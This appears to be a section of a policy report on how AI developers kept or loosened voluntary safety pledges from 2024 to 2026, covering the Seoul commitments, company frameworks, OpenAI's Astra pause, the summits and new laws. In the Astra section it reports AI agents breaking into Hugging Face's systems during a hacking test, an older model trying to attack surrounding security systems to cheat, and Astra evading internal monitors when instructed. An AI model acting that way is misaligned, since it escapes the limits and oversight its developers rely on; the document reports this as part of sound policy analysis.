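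The institutes therefore exist mostly because of public spending, while companies are willing to open their models to them partly because of the meetings and partly because of the American state's power. The American centre may soon show how long access can last without resources. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Companies may well keep sending the centre their models, since a weak tester makes few demands on them.

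## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. Anyone can check which companies published one on time, whereas the White House had asked companies for things that are hard to measure, such as advancing privacy. This makes the Seoul pledge the best test so far of whether a promise to a government changes what AI developers do.

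Under the pledge, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company's framework would also set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If a company could not keep them below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Read literally, this is a promise of costly restraint, which the White House commitments did not include.

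But the text let companies soften that promise in several ways. Each company would choose its own thresholds and could base them on a model's abilities, estimates of risk or "other relevant risk factors". A company could therefore write a threshold that depended on what its rivals had already released. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. Some went on both to tie thresholds to rivals' releases and to change their approach.

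### Who published, and when

Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined the pledge later. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that officials added further names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks companies' safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with a framework, all of which had signed the pledge.

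| First framework | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) | None |
| Rest of 2024 | Naver (June) | Magic (July) |
| Around the deadline, early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft (all February) | Nvidia |
| Late | xAI (draft in February 2025, final version in August) | None |
| None by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

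Ten of the sixteen original signers had published a framework by the end of 2025, and nobody penalised the six that had not. Some of the six could argue that the pledge never applied to them, because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But the South Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks even though they did not lead the field either. Of the nine American companies that signed at Seoul, seven had published something by the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft, and IBM and Inflection had not.

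### How many frameworks the pledge added

Three of the ten already had a framework when they signed, so the pledge can account for at most seven, or 44 percent of the original signers. Some of the seven might have published one anyway, because the idea was spreading before Seoul. Three companies had published frameworks in the eight months from September 2023 to May 2024. At that rate, about three more would have followed without the pledge in the nearly nine months before the deadline, so the pledge would have added about four.

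The dates suggest a somewhat higher number. After Naver published in June 2024, no other original signer published a first framework for the rest of the year. Six did so in February 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Companies working at their own pace would not have bunched together like that, so the deadline probably explains the timing of all six. A reasonable estimate is that the pledge led four to six of the sixteen companies, or 25 to 38 percent, to publish a framework they would not otherwise have published by then.

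Google DeepMind is a borderline case. It dates the first version of its safety framework to four days before the Seoul summit, when it must have known what it was about to sign. Counting it would raise the maximum from seven to eight. But the company had already told the British government in October 2023 that it was preparing a framework, so the summit probably affected the publication date more than the decision to write one. Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul commitments "an important step" when announcing the second version, which it published six days before the Paris summit.

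These results count against part of the prediction that companies which keep easy promises were mostly doing the same thing already, since only three of the ten were. For the largest American companies, though, the pledge may only have brought some of the documents forward by about a year. California and the European Union have since added safety frameworks to their rules, so Amazon or Meta might have needed one by 2026 anyway.

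### A Chinese pledge without a deadline

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. The signers included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the risks of advanced AI.

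Much of the Chinese commitments resembles the general practices in the Seoul text, but they did not ask each company for a framework with thresholds by a fixed date. No Chinese company appears on METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks. This is roughly what one would expect if the deadline mattered, but the comparison is not clean, because Chinese companies already had to register chatbots with the authorities and test their answers before offering them to the public. A company that answers to a regulator may see less point in publishing its own policy. Zhipu signed both pledges and still had no framework on METR's list, so the Seoul deadline did not work on every company that accepted it.

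The Chinese pledge is also harder to evaluate. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after signing, without a detailed account of its safety. It published safety tests that September with its *Nature* paper on the model, after the journal's reviewers asked for more information. The journal could refuse to publish the paper, which gave its reviewers more leverage than the industry alliance had.

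The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with risk thresholds in July 2025. Safety frameworks of this kind have therefore reached China, but through a research institute rather than the companies that made the promise.

### What the frameworks contain

METR checked each of the twelve documents for nine elements. The table shows how many frameworks included each one.

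| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

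Every company gave itself a way to revise its framework, but a third had no conditions for halting development. Of the sixteen companies that made the original promise, ten (63 percent) published a framework. Only six (38 percent) published one with the promised capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. Those six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI described when they would halt a release but not when they would halt development, although they had promised "not to develop or deploy".

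METR counts whether an element is present, but the passages it quotes vary greatly in strength. OpenAI writes that it does not release models with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, while xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize". Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that helps terrorists no more than a rival's existing model does might never reach those thresholds.

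Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied a much stricter standard to the same twelve frameworks in December 2025. They drew up 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. METR found such conditions in eight of the twelve frameworks, and the findings probably differ because Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state precisely when the conditions apply.

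The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, reached a similar verdict on companies' safety practices more broadly when its panel of experts graded seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or surpasses people. The panel judged companies against what it thinks safety requires, and a company can improve a great deal and still fall far short of that. A low grade therefore shows that a framework is weak, but it is little help in judging what the pledge changed.

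### Reports that came late

The Seoul signers also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. The text lists this among "current best practices" but gives no date for it. The missing date was the central issue in three disputes in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google, which had called the March version experimental, replied that it was honouring its commitments. Both sides could find support in the text of the commitments, because Google did publish a report, but three weeks late. People were already using the model during those weeks. For a company that replaces its best model every four months, three weeks is nearly a fifth of the time each model is its newest.

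In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, since OpenAI already sold stronger models, but the case also shows that a company can decide for itself which models the commitments cover. The clearest lapse came from xAI, which released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report about six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company.

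All three companies had accepted the pledge, and writing up tests is one of its easiest requirements. Competition to release models quickly was apparently enough to delay even that. Critics could cite the pledge against the companies, and two of the three reports eventually appeared, but nobody can say whether they would have appeared more slowly without the pledge.

### Safeguards that a framework brought about

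A framework can matter more than its grade suggests if people inside the company treat it as a rule. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promises to adopt stricter safeguards if a model gains certain abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

Anthropic called the first such upgrade ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. In October 2024, it described the planned safeguards on the page where it records changes to its policy. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen text, would check users' questions and the model's answers as they appeared. Others would search past conversations for misuse, and staff would fix any jailbreak that got through. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though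 it had not confirmed this.

Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with speeding up work on such safeguards by making them a requirement for launching a model. The company has an interest in making this claim, but its October 2024 plan makes the claim more credible, because Anthropic wrote down the safeguards well before it had a model that needed them. Screening every conversation also uses computing power and sometimes blocks innocent users, which a company that cared only about sales would avoid. Anthropic adds that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

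Anthropic loosened parts of its safety policy. In the policy's first year, the company completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and the next version extended the limit to six months. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, so a theft by one of a few employees would add little risk. The argument is coherent, but companies will rarely miss their own standards if they can rewrite them a week before they apply.

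The Seoul summit deserves little credit for these safeguards. Anthropic published its policy eight months before the summit, and METR had proposed the idea. At most, the pledge made it more awkward for Anthropic to abandon the policy later.

### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies that had frameworks before Seoul have since revised them to take their rivals into account. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), states that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also lists other companies' models as a factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if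 similar models are already available with few safeguards.

This rule can justify a low-risk release, but it can also leave a large risk that no company counts. Suppose the first unprotected model of a certain kind raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 2 percentage points because it gives attackers a new ability. A second such model gives them almost nothing new and adds only 0.2 points, so a company that looks at the added risk has a fairly good case for releasing it. But if two companies are about to release such models at the same time and each expects the other to go first, each counts its own contribution as 0.2 points, and neither takes responsibility for the 2-point increase.

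OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, which made its own restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, and that it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the old scale rated a model after safeguards and the new one rates its abilities before them. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

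Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that requirement in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

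Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Some of the security that its higher levels would have required was beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable governments from stealing a model is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments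 would act by the time models became this capable, but they mostly had not.

Semafor reported a blunter version from an executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all developers' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. But Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic explained its changes at length, so it probably kept the letter of the Seoul pledge while giving up the part that would have burdened it most.

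The problem with thresholds is real, since a promise to pause at a point nobody can identify isn't worth much. But the argument about rivals would have been just as valid in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore loosened the promise before keeping it would have meant falling behind. This fits the prediction that developers loosen promises of restraint when rivals do not match them, and is perhaps a stronger result, since Anthropic loosened its promise when it only expected a careless rival to move ahead.

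Anthropic replaced the pause with conditional promises. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies them to AI models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

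In the two-developer game, the second of these is a promise to test if the rival tests. Such promises can support cooperation when the gain from skipping tests is small enough, but a developer must be very confident that its rivals are careful. Suppose four competitors are close behind and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each is careful. If they decide independently, the chance that all four are careful is only 66 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all four, Anthropic would have to be more than 97 percent sure of each. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when restraint would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

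These promises could apply more often if companies had better information about each other. An outside body that inspected all the developers and published whether each had made its case would give Anthropic the evidence it needs. For now, each company must rely mostly on what its rivals publish, and those rivals have reason to appear careful.

In revising their frameworks, companies have generally added promises to test and publish but made their promises to stop more conditional. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, Google raised its minimum security against theft and began tracking dangers at a lower level of model ability, but still relied on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders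 review it.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The best evidence that a framework can slow a developer down comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured the computers it uses to train and test models. Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

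OpenAI then stopped any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also begun to monitor its models much more closely during training. It estimated that monitoring added about $20 to every $100 of computing power spent on running the monitored models.

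OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but did not say for how long. The new restrictions probably held the model back by at most 27 days, the time between the first warning and the release, unless OpenAI had already postponed it because of the break-in.

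The break-in alone would have led almost any company to tighten its security, so the first two-week pause is weak evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence, because Astra had nothing to do with the break-in and OpenAI had decided in advance what a Critical model would require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI did broadly what this rule required, and gave something up to do so.

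The work also seems to have changed the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. In another test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older model tried this in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did.

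OpenAI set the threshold, ran these tests and decided the results were good enough. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Those monitors are one of the safeguards that justified the release. OpenAI also judged that Astra was much less inclined to misbehave. That may make up for these abilities, but a stricter judge could have delayed the release.

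Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July, just before these events, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. At Seoul the company had promised to give its framework "sufficient resources", but it publishes nothing that would let outsiders check whether it has done so.

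As with Anthropic's safeguards, the Seoul pledge probably contributed little, because OpenAI had its first framework five months before the summit. The delay of a few weeks was also too short to count against the prediction about costly restraint. Still, it shows that a company can briefly slow its most important project because of a rule it wrote for itself, even after allowing itself to relax the rule if rivals did not follow it.

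Google went further in one respect at the end of September. Because of safety concerns, it gave only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model under the company's framework and includes outside test results. The framework may have led to the restriction, but Google announced the restriction a day after signing the September accord with the White House and four weeks after OpenAI had limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Restricting a model also costs less than shelving it, because customers with access can still pay for it.

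## The summits in Paris and New Delhi and the shared scientific reports, 2025 to 2026

The governments that had asked for safety frameworks at Seoul soon turned to other subjects. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* lists three original aims for the summits: to strengthen the science of AI risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross borders. France hosted the next full summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and spread the programme over five themes, including work, culture and AI in the public interest. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

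*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each summit's declaration mentioned AI safety. The table shows these counts alongside what companies promised.

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" | Endorsed by | Main joint promise by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Let governments test new models |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | Publish a safety framework by the next summit |
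| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nothing new on safety |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Publish data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |

Counting words is crude, and the New Delhi declaration does call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", but the companies' promises changed in the same direction.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety" and wanted to talk about opportunities. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia, although the head of the American delegation said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty,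 safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as possible openness to voluntary cooperation. The United States may also have signed simply because the declaration required very little of its signatories.

The hosts had good reasons to change the summits' focus. Most of the countries that joined after Seoul use AI models that others build. India produces nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has about 3 percent of the world's data centre capacity, so an Indian minister can show voters a new data centre much more easily than a safety test in California.

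Before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed three signs of success: a future for the summit series, senior American and Chinese participation, and progress on the safety commitments. The series continued, and both countries sent senior politicians. Several companies also published frameworks in time for the summit, but the governments made little use of them.

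### Two promises due in Geneva

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that they promised to publish anonymised statistics on AI use by the next summit, to help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised better testing in different languages and cultures. The official wording, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), gives companies "flexibility" in how they do this.

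Some signers were already doing both things they had pledged. Anthropic had published statistics on how its models were used since February 2025. OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September and a test of Indian languages and culture in November. The pledge probably added little for these two companies, though it might add more for a company that had not already done such work.

The promise about languages could improve safety, though its main purpose is to make AI more useful outside the English-speaking world. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with fewer speakers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners in other governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and found that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially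 outside English.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which describes these results and cites the New Delhi commitments. It suggests that developers test a few important languages thoroughly and the rest more lightly. The pledge is therefore at least reflected in the industry's guidance, but there is no public sign yet that any developer has changed its tests because of it.

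Safety campaigners had wanted more from the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", set a budget of about six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti in charge, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and reliable and responsible development. Neither sets out anything specific for AI developers to do. Bharadwaj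 suggests that Switzerland could start talks on an international body that would audit AI models for the whole world. It would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that Gianotti ran until 2025.

The Geneva summit will be a fair test of the promise to publish usage statistics, because anyone can check who has done so by then. The promise on languages will be harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure it.

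### National totals of promised investment

Summit hosts now announce national totals of planned investment in AI. Like the targets in an indicative plan, these totals set expectations for growth. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) notes that the European Commission launched a €200 billion public-private partnership at the same summit. In New Delhi, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

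The Indian total is hard to reconcile with the individual pledges. The two largest came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance Industries, which pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which pledged $100 billion by 2035. At an even rate, they would together spend about $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft and Google restated earlier promises of $17.5 billion and $15 billion for India. Even if both spent all of that in two years, the four companies would spend only about $84 billion.

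Summit organisers add up what companies announce, and nobody has to check whether there will be enough electricity, for example. Singh and colleagues cite a projection that India's data centre capacity will grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030, and warn that the power lines to support this growth do not yet exist. French planners in the 1960s would have caught a mismatch like this when they reconciled their industries' figures.

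### What Reliance had already decided

Reliance's pledge of $110 billion over seven years was the largest of the New Delhi summit. Lokmat Times' *Jio Intelligence to Invest Rs 10 Lakh Crore* (2026) reported that when the company's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, announced it, he said Reliance had already started building data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* reported that Reliance had also agreed in November 2025 to build a one-gigawatt twin of that campus in Andhra Pradesh. The summit cannot have caused either decision. Apparently only the total and the seven-year period were new.

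Spread evenly, the pledge comes to almost $16 billion a year. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar Gujarat* (2026) gives the company's cash profit for the year to March 2026 as $18.1 billion, so each year's spending would equal about 87 percent of that profit. Although Reliance is India's largest private company, it will almost certainly need lenders, partners or tenants.

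In June, Meta agreed to lease a 168-megawatt data centre that Reliance is to deliver at Jamnagar within two years, and to cover all the centre's operating costs, according to Indian Chemical News' *Reliance and Meta partner to build India's first AI-enabled data centre* (2026). The signed lease gave Reliance better assurance of demand than any shared forecast. The summit may have helped the two companies reach a deal, but they had already announced a joint venture in August 2025.

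Reliance had built little of this by the middle of 2026. Akash Ambani told shareholders in June that the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar would start up by the end of the year (Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026)). Singh and colleagues put the cost of developing a data centre in India at $7 per watt, or $840 million for 120 megawatts, though this probably leaves out the chips. Njeh's *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (2026) reported that in November President Macron set a European target of one gigawatt of computing capacity for about €50 billion. At that price, the 120 megawatts at Jamnagar would cost about $7 billion, or 6 percent of the pledge.

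The announcement could still have affected other firms. A maker of electrical transformers that hears about $110 billion of data centres may decide to expand, which would make it easier for Reliance to build. But shortly before the summit, the Indian government introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian data centres. Any extra investment could therefore be a response to the tax holiday, much as French firms in the 1950s could have been responding to cheap credit.

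### The French total, nearly two years on

The French promises have had longer to take effect. *Follow the money*, an article on France's data centres, cites a report in the newspaper La Tribune that the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion within ten months. A secured project, however, may have no more than a site and a financing plan. In May 2026 a government-established working group, Groupe de travail numérique (2026), wrote that France still had to turn the €109 billion into real projects.

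France held another investment summit in June 2026. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, counted €93 billion of announcements. Only €45 billion of that, all from the Japanese company SoftBank, was firmly committed by contract. The rest included plans spread over many years and maximum amounts that depended on conditions. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gave a higher total and reported warnings that grid connections and permits could delay the projects.

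These announcements fit the prediction that shared expectations of fast progress encourage investment more than restraint, but they are weak evidence for it. AI companies were already spending heavily around the world, and much of this money would have gone into data centres somewhere even without the summits. A summit may have more influence on which country gets the data centres than on whether they are built. Companies also have a good reason to hold announcements until a summit, when a president will be on stage.

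### Reporting to the OECD

Governments kept one safety programme going outside the summits' main agenda. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. The code has eleven points, including testing for risks and investing in security. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a scheme for companies to report how they follow the code.

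Thirteen companies initially promised to report. Five were large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), one was the American software company Salesforce, and seven were Japanese. Japan had led the Hiroshima process, so its government's encouragement probably explains why so many of its companies took part. The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. By then the participants included several much smaller organisations and a private school in South Korea, but not Meta or xAI.

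Each participant answers the same questions in its own words, and the OECD does not check whether they are true. It reviewed the first reports and found that organisations assessed risks in very different ways, and that many had made little progress on labelling AI-generated content. The scheme makes companies easier to compare, but it probably revealed little about the five American developers, which had already published long accounts of their safety work. It may have revealed more about the Japanese companies, which had drawn less scrutiny.

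Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology evaluated the answers and recommended ways to improve them, and the OECD is preparing a second version of the questionnaire. Companies are asked for regular updates but face no penalty if they stop reporting. The New Delhi signers are expected to report their progress through the scheme, which gives Meta a reason to join it.

### A scientific report with a hundred authors

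Of the summits' original aims, the first, a firmer science of AI risk, has lasted best. Governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Two short updates followed that autumn, and the second edition appeared in February 2026, two weeks before New Delhi.

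Bengio and a team of writers draft the report from published research. They get comments on the drafts from a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD, and from outside reviewers, some of them from AI companies. Around a hundred experts contributed to each full edition. Governments cannot veto any of the text, and the report records disagreements among the experts. It does not recommend policies. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and this weakened the report's standing in the country where most leading developers are based.

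Japan's Delphi surveys mainly ask experts to guess dates, whereas the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, mainly summarises what AI models can do, what might go wrong and how well the known safeguards work. This avoids the false agreement that a second round of Delphi questions can produce, but leaves few dated predictions to score later.

A yearly report on AI quickly goes out of date. The writers finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which were so much better than those of earlier models that Bengio added a note about them before publication. A developer that replaces its best model every four months releases three between one edition and the next. The short updates in 2025 were a sensible response.

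In October 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science also published five scenarios for the world in 2030, ranging from an AI that escapes control to one that falls short of expectations. It did not assign them probabilities. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety could use the scenarios to identify risks it had missed, but not to estimate how likely its rivals were to be careful.

### Who acted on the report

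The report is written for governments, and they have made some use of it. The UN set up its own scientific panel, with Bengio as one of two chairs. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the preliminary report as a shared evidence base for the UN's member states. The panel warns that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. Bengio's first report described the same problem.

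Even here, the report's own effect is hard to isolate, because Bengio also helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. If an idea from the report appears in the code, it may have come from the report or from Bengio himself. Evaluators of earlier foresight programmes had the same difficulty when the experts involved already advised ministers.

There is much less evidence that the report has influenced developers. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on languages cites it in a footnote to support the point that researchers have neglected safety in languages other than English. This shows some influence on a document written for developers, but the citation concerns a research gap, not a change in anyone's tests. No leading developer has publicly said that the report led it to add a safeguard or delay a release.

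This is not very surprising, because developers already know most of what is in the report. It relies on published research, much of it from the companies themselves. The second edition discusses "if-then" commitments of the kind that Anthropic's policy had contained since September 2023, before governments commissioned the report. Developers also see test results for their unreleased models months before any outside scientist can write about them.

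Specific findings about a company's own product are more useful to it than a shared scientific report. OpenAI could not have learned from Bengio's report about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the American testing centre found. The report might still have affected companies, for instance by giving a safety researcher an argument to use with managers, or by helping a smaller developer decide what to test. Such effects would rarely leave a public record, just as British foresight panels left few traces inside companies.

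Bengio has not claimed that developers changed course. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he said that the companies building the most powerful AI admit the risk of catastrophe "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" and describe themselves as locked in a race. He was urging governments to act, which gave him reason to stress the companies' failures, but as the report's chair he also had reason to mention any success the report had with them.

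## What changed when similar duties became law, 2025 to 2026

By the time Bengio spoke at the Security Council, the European Union and California had turned several of the developers' promises into law. These companies have therefore taken on similar obligations twice, first as pledges and then as legal duties, much as European carmakers did with carbon dioxide emissions.

The European rules, part of the AI Act, apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

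| Law | Main safety duties of the largest developers | Dates | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
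| RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers in Europe had duties that the European Commission could not enforce. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

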